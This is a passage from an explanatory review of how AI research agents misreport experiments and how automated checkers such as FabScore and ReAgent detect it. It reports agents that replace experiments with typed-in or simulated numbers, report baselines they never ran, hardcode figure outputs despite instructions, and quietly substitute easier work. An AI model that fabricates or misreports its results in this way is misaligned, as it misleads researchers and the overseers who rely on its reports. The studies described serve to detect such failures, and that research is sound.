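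Testing five claims may also take almost as much compute as testing many more. If the 48 numbers come from 12 training runs with four numbers each, five claims picked at random will usually require four or five runs. Comparing a finished run's other numbers with the paper takes very little extra work, so it is better to pick five runs at random and check all 20 numbers they produce.

The results to rerun should be chosen at random, or at least kept unknown to the agent while it writes. A checker that always tests the main table would miss invented ablations like those described in Miyai and colleagues' study.

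Sampling claims works much better for a large collection of papers than for one paper. If about a fifth of claims are wrong, testing one random claim from each of 500 papers would estimate the average share of wrong claims to within about four percentage points. Testing five random claims from a single paper and finding them all correct is weak reassurance, because a paper with ten wrong claims would pass that test 29% of the time.

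## How often is the checker itself wrong?

The sampling figures above assume that the checker judges every claim correctly, but a checker sometimes calls a sound claim wrong (a false accusation) or passes a wrong one (a missed error). Precision is the share of its accusations that are correct, and recall is the share of all wrong claims that it finds. A checker can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a checker that makes only one accusation, and makes it correctly, has 100% precision however many errors it missed.

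### FabScore's accusations

Chen and colleagues tested FabScore on 30 randomly selected papers with two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4). Six people with experience in AI research then examined the claims the agents called fabricated. Two of them judged each claim separately and then agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims called fabricated | 144 | 337 |
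| Confirmed by the researchers | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed, with the right type of fabrication | 119 | 249 |

Claude Code wrongly flagged only two claims as fabricated. The researchers judged one to be verified and found no code for the other. More often, it named the wrong type of fabrication. In 18 cases, it placed the fault in the reported number when the researchers found it in the experiment. Chen and colleagues think it tended to stop once it noticed that a number conflicted with a log, without looking further into the code. FabScore's split between experiment and result fabrications is therefore less reliable than its total.

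In 58 of Codex's 67 false accusations, the researchers thought there was too little evidence to decide, and in the other 9 they judged the claim to be correct. So when Codex made a false accusation, it had usually treated a gap in the evidence as proof of an error, which FabScore's instructions forbid.

The 98.6% may be slightly too high, because the researchers could see the agent's verdict and explanation as they worked, and a plausible explanation can sway a reader. Even without that influence, people don't always label the same claim the same way. In the log study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one annotator relabeled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels and gave 15 of them the same label.

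The effective sample is also smaller than 144 accusations, because one faulty script can lead to dozens of accusations that the researchers would probably confirm or reject together. Even if all 144 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's precision would run from about 95% to 99.8%.

### The errors FabScore missed

Chen and colleagues examined only claims that an agent had flagged, so their test doesn't measure recall. They explain that finding every error in a paper by hand takes too much work.

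But comparing the two agents gives a clue to how many wrong claims a checker misses. In the same 30 papers, the researchers confirmed that 270 of the claims Codex flagged were wrong, compared with only 142 of those Claude Code flagged. If both agents judged the same list of claims, at least 270 of those claims were wrong, so Claude Code caught at most about 53% of the wrong ones (142/270).

Codex and Claude Code may have worked from different lists of claims, because in FabScore the coding agent also extracts the claims. Codex could have split a sentence into two claims where Claude Code recorded one, or listed more of a table's values. Large tables could also account for much of the gap. If Claude Code overlooked one faulty script that produced 100 values, it would miss 100 claims.

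If the lists were the same, Claude Code found at most 53% of the errors, because that figure assumes that Codex found every error Claude Code did. If Codex missed 42 of Claude Code's 142 confirmed errors, for instance, at least 312 claims were wrong, and Claude Code found no more than 46% of them. Any errors that both agents missed would lower the figure further.

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for their main evaluation because they considered precision critical. Claude Code's precision is high but its recall is doubtful, so FabScore's failure rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

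A separate review of papers by FARS also suggests that FabScore misses errors. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave volunteer reviewers the code, logs and raw output behind the system's papers. The reviewers reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%), while FabScore found a fabrication in 3 of the 30 FARS papers it checked (10%). The figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers also looked for nonexistent citations, false claims of novelty and other problems that FabScore doesn't check for. Because FabScore checked only 30 papers, chance could also explain much of the gap.

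The volunteers may have missed errors too. They raised 47 flags across the 39 papers, so at least 31 papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Some of those papers had only one reviewer, but for others a second reviewer may have seen the same files and reported nothing.

### Why AI reviewers noticed so little

Claude Code detected 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the Agents4Science submissions, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of them. The share depended on the type of error:

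| Type of fabrication | Detected by FabScore | Also questioned by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |

The reviewers relied mainly on the text of the paper. Chen and colleagues sorted the 49 reviews that raised a relevant concern by the type of problem mentioned. In 63.3%, it was a contradiction within the paper, and in only two reviews (4.1%), it was a mismatch between the paper and its code. If the code computes a metric incorrectly, the text and tables can still agree with each other, leaving no contradiction for a reader to notice. This explains why the reviewers did worst on experiment fabrications.

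The 13.8% is not the AI reviewers' recall, because the comparison starts from FabScore's detections and leaves out any errors that the reviewers noticed and FabScore missed. A reviewer also has no reason to list every affected number. One comment about a doubtful metric may apply to 40 values, and another language model had to judge whether the comment covered each one.

### ReAgent on 96 repositories

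Shen and colleagues were able to measure both kinds of mistake because they established the correct answer for all 96 repositories in their study. Three Claude models first looked for possible conflicts between each paper and its code. Three of the researchers then checked every candidate and inspected the repositories where the models had found none. They judged 28 repositories inconsistent and 68 consistent.

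In its static stage, ReAgent classified 78.1% of the repositories correctly. That is only 7.3 percentage points better than a checker that never flagged anything, which would score 70.8% by being right about all 68 consistent repositories.

Precision is more informative here. Shen and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from two figures they do report. ReAgent's recall was 82.14%, which is 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories. Its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.66%. For this test, the F1-score is

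$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags} + \text{inconsistent repositories}}$$

ReAgent correctly flagged 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories. Its F1 score of 68.66% implies that it flagged 39 repositories in total, so 16 of its flags were wrong and its precision was about 59%.

The same calculation works for the two baselines, Codex and Static-Audit. Shen and colleagues adapted Static-Audit from the 2025 study of hidden errors in AI scientist systems. All three methods used GPT-5.4.

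| Method | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 70.8% |
| Flag everything | 96 | 28 | 29.2% | 100% | 29.2% |
| Static-Audit | 94 | 28 | 29.8% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 28.8% | 67.9% | 41.7% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 59.0% | 82.1% | 78.1% |

Static-Audit flagged all but two of the repositories, so its perfect recall means very little. Codex's flags were no more precise than flags placed at random. Both methods did worse because one problem was enough to count a whole repository as inconsistent, and a checker that reports every small doubt will flag almost every repository. Static-Audit was also built to find other kinds of problem, such as misuse of benchmarks.

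ReAgent's rerun stage did better, correctly judging whether a run supported the paper's results 90.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for Codex. But only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, so always answering "not supported" would have scored about 66%. Broken repositories also raise the score, because a failed run counts as the correct answer if nobody else could run the code either.

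ReAgent got both stages right for 70.8% of the repositories, and Codex did for 35%. The best strategy without looking at any files would be to call every repository consistent and every result unsupported, which would get both stages right for 43 repositories, or 45%. ReAgent's score happens to equal the static score for flagging nothing, but it measures a much harder task.

Some of the 16 ReAgent flags that the study counted as false accusations may have been correct, because the study would have counted a flag as an error if it identified a real conflict that the Claude models and the researchers had all missed. All the repositories came from a single system, AutoSOTA, so the figures may not hold for papers by other agents.

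They would also change if the share of bad repositories changed. ReAgent wrongly flagged 16 of 68 consistent repositories, or about 24%. In a better collection of 100 repositories, with only 10 inconsistent, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 90. Its precision would fall to 28%, even though its error rates had not changed. As agents make fewer errors, a checker must wrongly flag a smaller share of consistent repositories to keep the same precision.

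FabScore's 98.6% and ReAgent's 59% don't show which tool is more accurate, because FabScore's figure counts single claims and ReAgent's counts whole repositories, where one mistaken objection is enough to make the flag wrong. The people who confirmed FabScore's flags also started from its explanations, while ReAgent's output was compared with answers that others had worked out separately.

### Two judges and 30 submissions

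When a language model judges a whole paper, the result can depend heavily on which model is used. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades each submission four times against a list of criteria. The integrity criteria include whether the numbers trace to recorded output and whether the described method matches the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria.

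The official judge had passed 6 of the 30 on integrity, and the second judge passed 12. The two agreed on 22. Of the other 8, the second judge passed 7 and the official judge passed 1.

Random variation explains little of this. The official judge's four gradings all agreed on 90% of the criteria, and the second judge was at least as consistent on the few submissions it graded more than once. But this consistency doesn't show that either judge's grades were correct.

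The judges' failure rates were closer on single criteria. On average, the official judge failed about 16% of a submission's integrity criteria and the second judge about 11%. The gap is wider for whole submissions because a submission must pass all of its roughly 18 criteria. If a judge wrongly failed just 2% of criteria at random, a submission that deserved to pass all 18 would fail about 30% of the time.

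The rankings were more stable than the pass rates. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by agents built on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Readers can therefore trust the order of the three groups more than the pass rates. With 30 submissions, even the order is uncertain, and readers can infer little from it about individual agents.

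### A judge from the same company

Both judges graded papers by agents from their own company, including papers by their own model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models recognised their own writing and preferred it. A judge that uses the same model as the agent may also misread a piece of code in the same way the agent did, and so miss the error even without any preference for its own work.

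The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge failed.

| Agents from | Official judge (OpenAI) | Second judge (Anthropic) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 points |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 points |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 points |

The Anthropic judge was more lenient than the official judge toward every group, and most of all toward Anthropic's own agents. This is consistent with favoritism, but a gap this large between Anthropic's agents and the others would arise by chance about one time in six. Comparing the drops in percentage points is also slightly misleading, because OpenAI's agents failed so few criteria under the official judge that their failure rate could hardly fall by more than 3.5 points. In relative terms, their rate fell by 63%, compared with 51% for Anthropic's agents, so by this measure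 the Anthropic judge was most lenient toward OpenAI's agents.

The same numbers could also mean that GPT-6 Astra graded Anthropic's agents too harshly. Nobody has settled which judge was right on the 438 criteria where they disagreed, and the judges ran in different software with different access to files. Still, the second judge's grades make it less likely that OpenAI's agents came first only because an OpenAI model graded them.

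A similar question applies to FabScore, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked papers that included some written by older Claude models. Chen and colleagues give one precision figure for all 30 papers in their test, which would hide any difference in precision between the Claude-written papers and the rest. Adding a second judge from another company is an inexpensive safeguard, since a person should then read the papers on which the two disagree.

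### What each mistake costs

A false accusation can get a sound paper rejected and harm the people who submitted it, especially if the checker's report uses the word "fabrication", which most readers take to mean fraud. A missed error leaves a wrong result for others to use. That result can do more harm after a check than before one, because readers trust a paper that has passed and are less likely to open the files themselves.

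How much precision a checker needs depends on these costs. Let $q$ be its precision, $F$ the harm from a false accusation and $M$ the harm from ignoring a real error. Acting on a flag without further review does less harm on average than ignoring it if

$$q\,M > (1-q)\,F, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{F}{M} < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

For Claude Code in FabScore, the limit is 142/2 = 71, so acting on its flags makes sense unless a false accusation is more than 71 times as harmful as a missed error. The limit is about 4 for Codex in FabScore and only 1.4 for ReAgent's static stage. An editor who thinks rejecting a sound paper is ten times worse than publishing a faulty one shouldn't reject a paper based only on a flag from that stage.

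False accusations do less harm when a research team checks its own draft before anyone else sees it, because each one wastes only a few minutes. A missed error may end up in print. Codex's longer list could therefore be better for this purpose, since it contained almost twice as many confirmed errors.

### When a person has to look

A person should confirm a "contradicted" verdict before anyone publishes it or rejects a paper because of it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) used this kind of check when looking for answers in which a language model falsely claimed to have run a calculation. A text search flagged 26 answers, and two automated annotators judged each one against a written definition. They disagreed about one answer, which the study counted as honest, and agreed that ten others contained false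 claims. Two experts then read those ten answers in full, along with the code that had run and its output, and confirmed the judgment in every case.

Verdicts of "unverifiable" also need human review if anything depends on them. A checker can easily mistake a missing file for evidence of fabrication, as Codex did with the 58 claims it wrongly called fabricated. Claims that the log checker leaves uncertified need the same review, since most of them are sound.

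Reviewing only the flagged repositories is much less work than checking all of them. In Shen and colleagues' study, a person who did this would have examined 39 repositories and seen 23 of the 28 inconsistent ones, but missed the other 5, which were among the 57 that ReAgent had passed.

Checking a random sample of passed claims would show how common such errors are. FabScore marked about 3,490 claims as verified. If people checked 300 of them at random and found no errors, the error rate among the verified claims would very probably be below 1%. Another option is to change a few correct numbers in a paper and count how many the checker catches, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did with their deliberately wrong values. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because a changed number conflicts with the logs, while a flawed experiment can produce logs that match the paper.

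## What share of agent reports fail?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents' papers conflict with the files behind them. The rates range from 5% of one agent's papers to all of the papers by six others. The studies include the tests of FabScore and ReAgent and the national-laboratory benchmark by Lee and colleagues. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent on open-ended machine learning research. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers and compared each paper with its files.

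| Agents and date | Study | Sample | Unit counted | Kind of check | Failing | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sources, 2024–2026 | Chen and colleagues (FabScore) | 144 papers | Claim (6,978) | Code, logs and some reruns | 21.2% | 28.8% |
| The same | The same | 144 papers | Paper with at least one failing claim | The same | 48% | Not counted |
| AutoSOTA, 2026 | Shen and colleagues | 96 repositories | Repository | Reading the code | 29% | 49% of the original 188 |
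| The same | The same | 96 repositories | Repository | Rerun | 66%, including blocked runs | The same |
| Nine agents, 2026 | Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | Paper | Language model reads paper and files | 84% | Counted as failing |
| MLR-Agent, 2025 | Chen and colleagues (MLR-Bench) | 10 tasks | Task | Review of the agent's output | About 80% | Not separated |
| Three coding agents, 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | 117 papers | Paper | Researchers compare paper and files | 38% | Not separated |

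Two of these rates come from adding up published results for smaller groups. The 48% rate is 69 of 144 papers, and the 38% rate is about 44 of 117.

### FabScore's four sources

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 30 papers each from the AI Scientist, FARS and MLR-Agent, the system built for *MLR-Bench*. They also ran it on all 27 accepted Agents4Science conference submissions that came with code and on a sample of 27 rejected ones.

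| Source | Claims | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Contradicted, of those decided | Papers with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent, 2025 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 55% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science accepted, 2025 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science rejected, 2025 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 64% | 81.5% |
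| FARS, 2026 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 6,978 | 21.2% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 47.9% |

FabScore contradicted 11.7% of the claims in the accepted conference papers, compared with 13.9% in the AI Scientist's papers. But it couldn't verify most of the conference papers' claims, and it contradicted 37% of those it could decide, so neither 11.7% nor 37% is a good estimate for the conference papers as a whole.

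Chen and colleagues write that MLR-Agent has the highest claim-level rate, but their chart shows a higher rate for the rejected conference papers. They may have meant the highest among the three automated systems.

They also report that 70.4% of the conference submissions contain at least one contradicted claim. The sample was evenly split, and the rate was about 59% for the 27 accepted papers and 82% for the 27 rejected ones. Among all submissions with code, the rate would be closer to one or the other, depending on how many the conference accepted. Reviewers may have tended to reject the worse papers, but with so few papers the gap could also be due to chance.

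The 1,479 contradicted claims are concentrated in 69 papers, at about 21 per paper. The other 75 papers have none, although some of them have many claims that FabScore could not decide. If the contradicted claims were spread evenly, nearly every paper with 48 claims would contain at least one. The overall share of contradicted claims, about a fifth, therefore does not describe a typical agent's paper.

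### AutoSOTA under two tests

AutoSOTA is an automated research system that tries to improve on the best existing models. The rates below come from the manual verdicts that Shen and colleagues used to test ReAgent, so ReAgent's mistakes don't affect them.

| | Metrics reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code matches the report | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Code conflicts with the report | 8 | 20 | 28 |
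| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

Only 25 repositories, or 26%, passed both tests. Of the 33 that reproduced the reported numbers, 8 had code that did something other than what the report described, so they would have passed if rerunning were the only test.

One of the inconsistent repositories contains a model that estimates how much each person benefits from a treatment. The report says the model's error fell from 0.1829 to 0.1539 because of a new input, each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment. But the code uses an S-learner, a standard technique in which a single model takes the treatment itself as an input. The program runs, so its output would not reveal the substitution.

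The 63 repositories that did not reproduce their metrics are harder to interpret, because they include both blocked runs and contradicted results, and Shen and colleagues don't say how many of each. ReAgent completed a run in 73 repositories, so at least 40 completed runs did not confirm the reported metrics, though some of these were only partial runs, as in the PSNR case.

The 28 conflicts between code and report also vary in seriousness. The most common were algorithms that differed substantially from the description (10) and test data or labels that leaked into training or tuning (7). Mismatched settings and methods missing from the code accounted for 4 each. One case involved typed-in results, one involved a module that never ran, and none involved an invented dataset. These add up to 27, which is fewer than the number of inconsistent repositories, so at least one repository must have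 failed only because of a problem in the remaining category, "Others", which includes missing dependencies and exposed passwords.

### Why 114 of 135 papers failed in *Into the Unknown*

Lee and colleagues gave the agents unusually good conditions. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and specified what a successful study would have to show. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the grading criteria. Six tasks came with eight H200 graphics processors, and there was no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times to let it review and finish its work.

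A paper passes the integrity test only if the judge, GPT-6 Astra, marks each criterion as satisfied in at least three of its four gradings. A tie or a claim that nobody can verify counts as a failure.

| Agent | Passed, of 15 papers | Passed at least 90% of criteria | Average share of criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
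| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. The rule that a paper must satisfy every criterion explains only some of the failures. Even if papers could miss a tenth of their criteria, only 31 would pass, because the six agents at the bottom of the table fail a third or more of their criteria on average.

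Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the judge as a language model that inspects the submitted files. It almost certainly did not repeat most of the experiments, because judging took about 63 hours in total, or 28 minutes per paper, while the agents needed more than 14 hours on average to produce one. The 84% is therefore mainly a rate of conflicts visible in the paper, code and logs. It also depends on the judge, since one based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

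The benchmark tests completeness and scientific success separately from integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, included everything the task required, and none met all of the scientists' conditions for success. An honest paper can still fail these tests. In one project, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its method missed the target and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials, and it made those results the focus of its paper.

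### Ten tasks and 117 papers

*MLR-Bench* reports that coding agents produce "fabricated or invalidated experimental results" in 80% of cases. This figure is widely cited, but it comes from a small sample. Most of the benchmark's 201 tasks tested only how well language models come up with ideas and write proposals. For the experiments, the researchers picked ten tasks that suited a coding agent and gave them to Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues interpret the 80% as a share of the coding tasks, which would mean eight out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. The model dates from early 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

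FabScore gives a lower figure for the same system, finding a contradicted claim in half of its 30 MLR-Agent papers. These are probably the same complete papers that *MLR-Bench* generated on the ten tasks, since they involve the same three language models. One explanation for the lower figure is that "invalidated" can include a badly designed experiment that the paper describes accurately, which FabScore would not count. FabScore also misses some errors.

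Zhang and colleagues tested newer agents on a larger sample. They gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) the same 13 computer science topics. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three per topic. Two of the researchers checked every paper against its code and results. They recorded a mismatch if a number differed from the output files, if the paper described a component that the code lacked, or if a stated setting differed from the one used.

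| Agent | Papers that conflict with their files | Papers with fake references | Score from the text alone | Score with access to the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Both sets of scores run from 0 to 10. The first comes from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. For the second, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code and logs. Claude Code scored half a point higher than Codex on the manuscript alone, but the gap almost disappeared when reviewers could also read the code and logs. This is consistent with the difference in their mismatch rates.

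The reviewers and their instructions changed along with access to the files, so the drop of 0.42 to 0.86 points can't be attributed to the files alone. The agents might have given lower scores even without the files. A better test would have the same reviewers score each paper with and without access to them.

### What goes wrong in the experiments

FabScore's contradicted claims come mostly from the experiment, not from the write-up. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the claims by cause. As shares of all 1,479 claims, its main categories are:

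| Cause | Share of contradicted claims |
|---|---|
| Typed-in or simulated values replace part of the experiment | 35% |
| A formula or metric is wrong | 19% |
| The code runs different steps, or runs them in a different order | 15% |
| The number conflicts with a saved log or file | 12% |
| Synthetic data replaces the real data described | 4% |

Typed-in and simulated values were rare in the other samples. Only two of the 135 papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark presented typed-in results as computed, and AutoSOTA had one such case in 96 repositories. Newer models may take this shortcut less often. Large tables also inflate the first row, because FabScore counts every affected number. Rejected conference papers account for more than half of the claims in FabScore's experiment category.

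The most common problem in the benchmark was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 of the 135 papers. Numbers in 85 papers conflicted with the evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these problems. In a sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled by hand, most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than invented.

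Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. *MLR-Bench* describes a similar pattern, in which an agent fills in a plausible result after its experiment fails. Zhang and colleagues saw this occasionally in Claude Code. Kimi Code more often invented results outright or reported baselines it had never run.

Kimi Code also planned far more than it carried out. It planned an average of 13.2 experiments per paper but finished the project in 4.1 hours, or about 19 minutes per planned experiment. Codex planned 5.7 and Claude Code 10.6, and both spent more than 70 minutes per planned experiment. Haste can't be the only cause of the mismatches, though, because Claude Code spent about as much time per experiment as Codex and had six times its mismatch rate.

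Many of Codex's papers were small pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers underpowered, meaning they used too few datasets, models or seeds to support a conclusion. The rate for Claude Code was 26%. An agent that attempts little has fewer chances to misreport something, so Codex's low failure rate does not by itself make its papers more useful.

Some errors survive an agent's review of its own work because its checks are weak. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that the work met a broader requirement. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at 7. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but took the list of expected runs from that script. The program reported that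 all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on this in later reviews, although four planned runs had never started.

In 34 of the 64 projects, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission. Both are dishonest only if the paper describes the original plan as if the agent had followed it.

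More computing time or power does not seem to help much. In the benchmark, the same agent's longer projects passed no more criteria than its shorter ones. When Zhang and colleagues repeated eight topics with Codex on more powerful processors, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

In the AutoSOTA data, the same system's failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only conflicts between code and report count, 29% of the 96 repositories fail. If failures to reproduce the metrics also count, 74% fail. If the 92 repositories that Shen and colleagues set aside for missing material are counted as failures too, the rate is 87% of the original 188.

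The unit being counted matters about as much. FabScore contradicted 21% of claims, and 48% of papers had at least one contradicted claim. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents failed 28% of the integrity criteria on average, while 84% of papers failed the whole test. Most of the fourfold gap between FabScore's 21% and the benchmark's 84% comes from comparing single claims with whole papers. The rates for single claims and single criteria, 21% and 28%, are much closer, although these units are not equivalent either. A criterion can cover every number in a paper, so one wrong number may be enough to fail it.

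The starting material also differs. The AI Scientist edits a working program that comes with fixed datasets, and FabScore found no data conflicts in the resulting papers. MLR-Agent starts without a program, and 13.6% of its claims conflicted with the data its code used. The supplied program and datasets probably explain part of this difference, because an agent that already has the right dataset doesn't need to make one up. But they don't prevent other errors, since the benchmark's agents all received the original study's code and data and still made errors.

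The best single estimate of the failure rate comes from the study whose agents, tasks and rules are closest to the case at hand. For a recent agent that works from existing code, AutoSOTA is a closer match than MLR-Agent. For papers that people and agents wrote together, only the Agents4Science sample applies, and it dates from 2025.

### Do newer systems do better?

FARS is the newest system in FabScore's sample and has by far the lowest failure rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that its more advanced models and its team of specialised agents may explain this. But the rates for the three automated systems rose from 13.9% of claims in 2024 to 50.9% in 2025 before falling to 0.4% in 2026, and the systems differ in design as well as age. FARS may also have more errors than FabScore detected, as reports from its volunteer reviewers suggest.

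*Into the Unknown* compares agents more fairly because they all did the same tasks under the same judge. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of 15 papers, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 passed none. These counts are weak evidence because the samples are small. If two agents were equally reliable, their counts would still differ by at least as much as Astra's and Sol's about one time in seven.

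The criteria give a clearer picture because there are more of them. Opus 5.5 satisfied 90.4% of the criteria and Opus 5 satisfied 59.5%, a gap too large to come from chance results on a few papers. Progress was not steady, as Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own high score calls for some caution, but the Claude-based judge ranked the three groups of developers in the same order.

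The developer matters more than the release date in these data. The three open-weight models were also current in August 2026, and all 45 of their papers failed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three agents built on models from about the same time had mismatch rates of 5%, 31% and 77%. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to report their work more accurately than the models they replaced, but an agent's paper can't be trusted just because its model is recent.

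### Human papers as a comparison

None of the five studies ran its check on papers by human authors, so it is unclear how much of a 48% or 84% failure rate is specific to agents. Human researchers also copy numbers into the wrong row, change their code after saving a result and leave settings out of their papers.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison of human and agent papers. They had the Stanford reviewer score 200 human papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. After weighting for the conference's acceptance rate, the human papers averaged 5.42, almost the same as Claude Code's 5.45. Claude Code's score fell to 4.60 when reviewers could see its files. The human papers went through only the text-based review, so their scores might also have dropped if reviewers had seen their files.

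Statcheck, an older program from psychology, checks human papers by recalculating p-values from the other statistics printed in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that used it on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. That is close to FabScore's 48%, but the checks are very different. Statcheck doesn't look at code or data, and it counts inconsistencies in the last decimal place, which may not affect any conclusion.

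Human papers have done better in reruns. Nadgir and colleagues matched 18 of 20 published results, but they tested only one result per paper. FabScore tests dozens per paper, so it has many more chances to find an error. A fair comparison would run the same checker on human and agent papers about similar topics, with equally complete code and logs.

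## What can pass a rerun and still be wrong?

A rerun that gives the reported number confirms that the code produces it, but the number may still not measure what the paper claims. In the AutoSOTA study by Shen and colleagues, the code conflicted with the report in 8 of the 33 repositories that reproduced their metrics (24%). The rate was 32% among the repositories that did not reproduce their metrics, and chance could easily explain the difference. In this sample, a successful rerun was little help in judging whether the code followed the described method.

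ReAgent's static check caught seven of the eight conflicts by reading the code. But its overall false-alarm rate was about 24%. At that rate, it would also have flagged about 6 of the 25 sound repositories that reproduced their metrics, and a person would have had to examine about 13 flags to confirm the seven real conflicts.

### Numbers that no experiment produced

A result typed into a script comes back unchanged in every rerun. Rerunning the script with new random seeds can expose this if the result should vary. New seeds would not expose the simulated success rate in the Agents4Science submission described earlier, because each one gives a slightly different and believable value.

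*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in physics. Agents in this benchmark must reproduce 30 published papers by writing the code from scratch. One task required a simulation of interacting quantum particles. The agent wrote much of the simulation, but one stage only repeated the warm-up, and the scripts that made the figures did not use the simulation. Instead, they computed the curves from exponential decay formulas with constants typed into the code. Rerunning the scripts would have produced the same curves, although several were wrong by orders of magnitude. The graders could detect this because experts had already computed the correct values.

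The instructions had forbidden typed-in outputs. According to Qiu and colleagues, the agent usually starts with a real attempt in these cases. It writes plausible simulation code, runs into an error or a very slow calculation, and then fills the output files some other way instead of finding the cause.

A static check can trace each figure back to the calculation behind it. A checker can also change something that the result should depend on and see whether the result changes. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers scores 95% on its test set, and the checker flips 20% of the test labels at random before running the scoring script again. If $s$ is the original score and $f$ is the share of flipped labels, the new score should be about

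$$s(1-f) + (1-s)f = 0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

If the script still gives a score near 95%, it isn't using those labels. This test catches typed-in scores, simulated scores and scripts that load different data. It requires no new training, but it can't detect a flaw in how the model was trained.

### Scripts that copy stored results

A script can also print a real result from an earlier run instead of computing it again. Baek and Pradel (2026) found in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* that a checker may take this shortcut itself. They built Artisan, an agent that is given a published paper and its files and writes a script to reproduce one of the paper's tables. They tested it on 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers by human authors.

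Artisan runs each script and compares the output with the table. A language model, called the method judge, then reads the script to see how it obtained the numbers. It sorts the scripts that match into three groups:

| How the script gets the numbers | With the method judge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction: runs the experiment as completely as possible | 24 | 9 |
| Last-mile reproduction: computes the table from stored raw data | 20 | 18 |
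| Copied results: reads the finished numbers from existing files or the paper | 2 | 21 |

When there was no method judge, more than a third of the 60 scripts produced the right table without testing anything. Baek and Pradel accept last-mile reproductions, which start from stored data, because some full experiments take hundreds of hours. But rerunning a script from stored data can't confirm where the data came from, so the checker's verdict should include the point where the rerun began.

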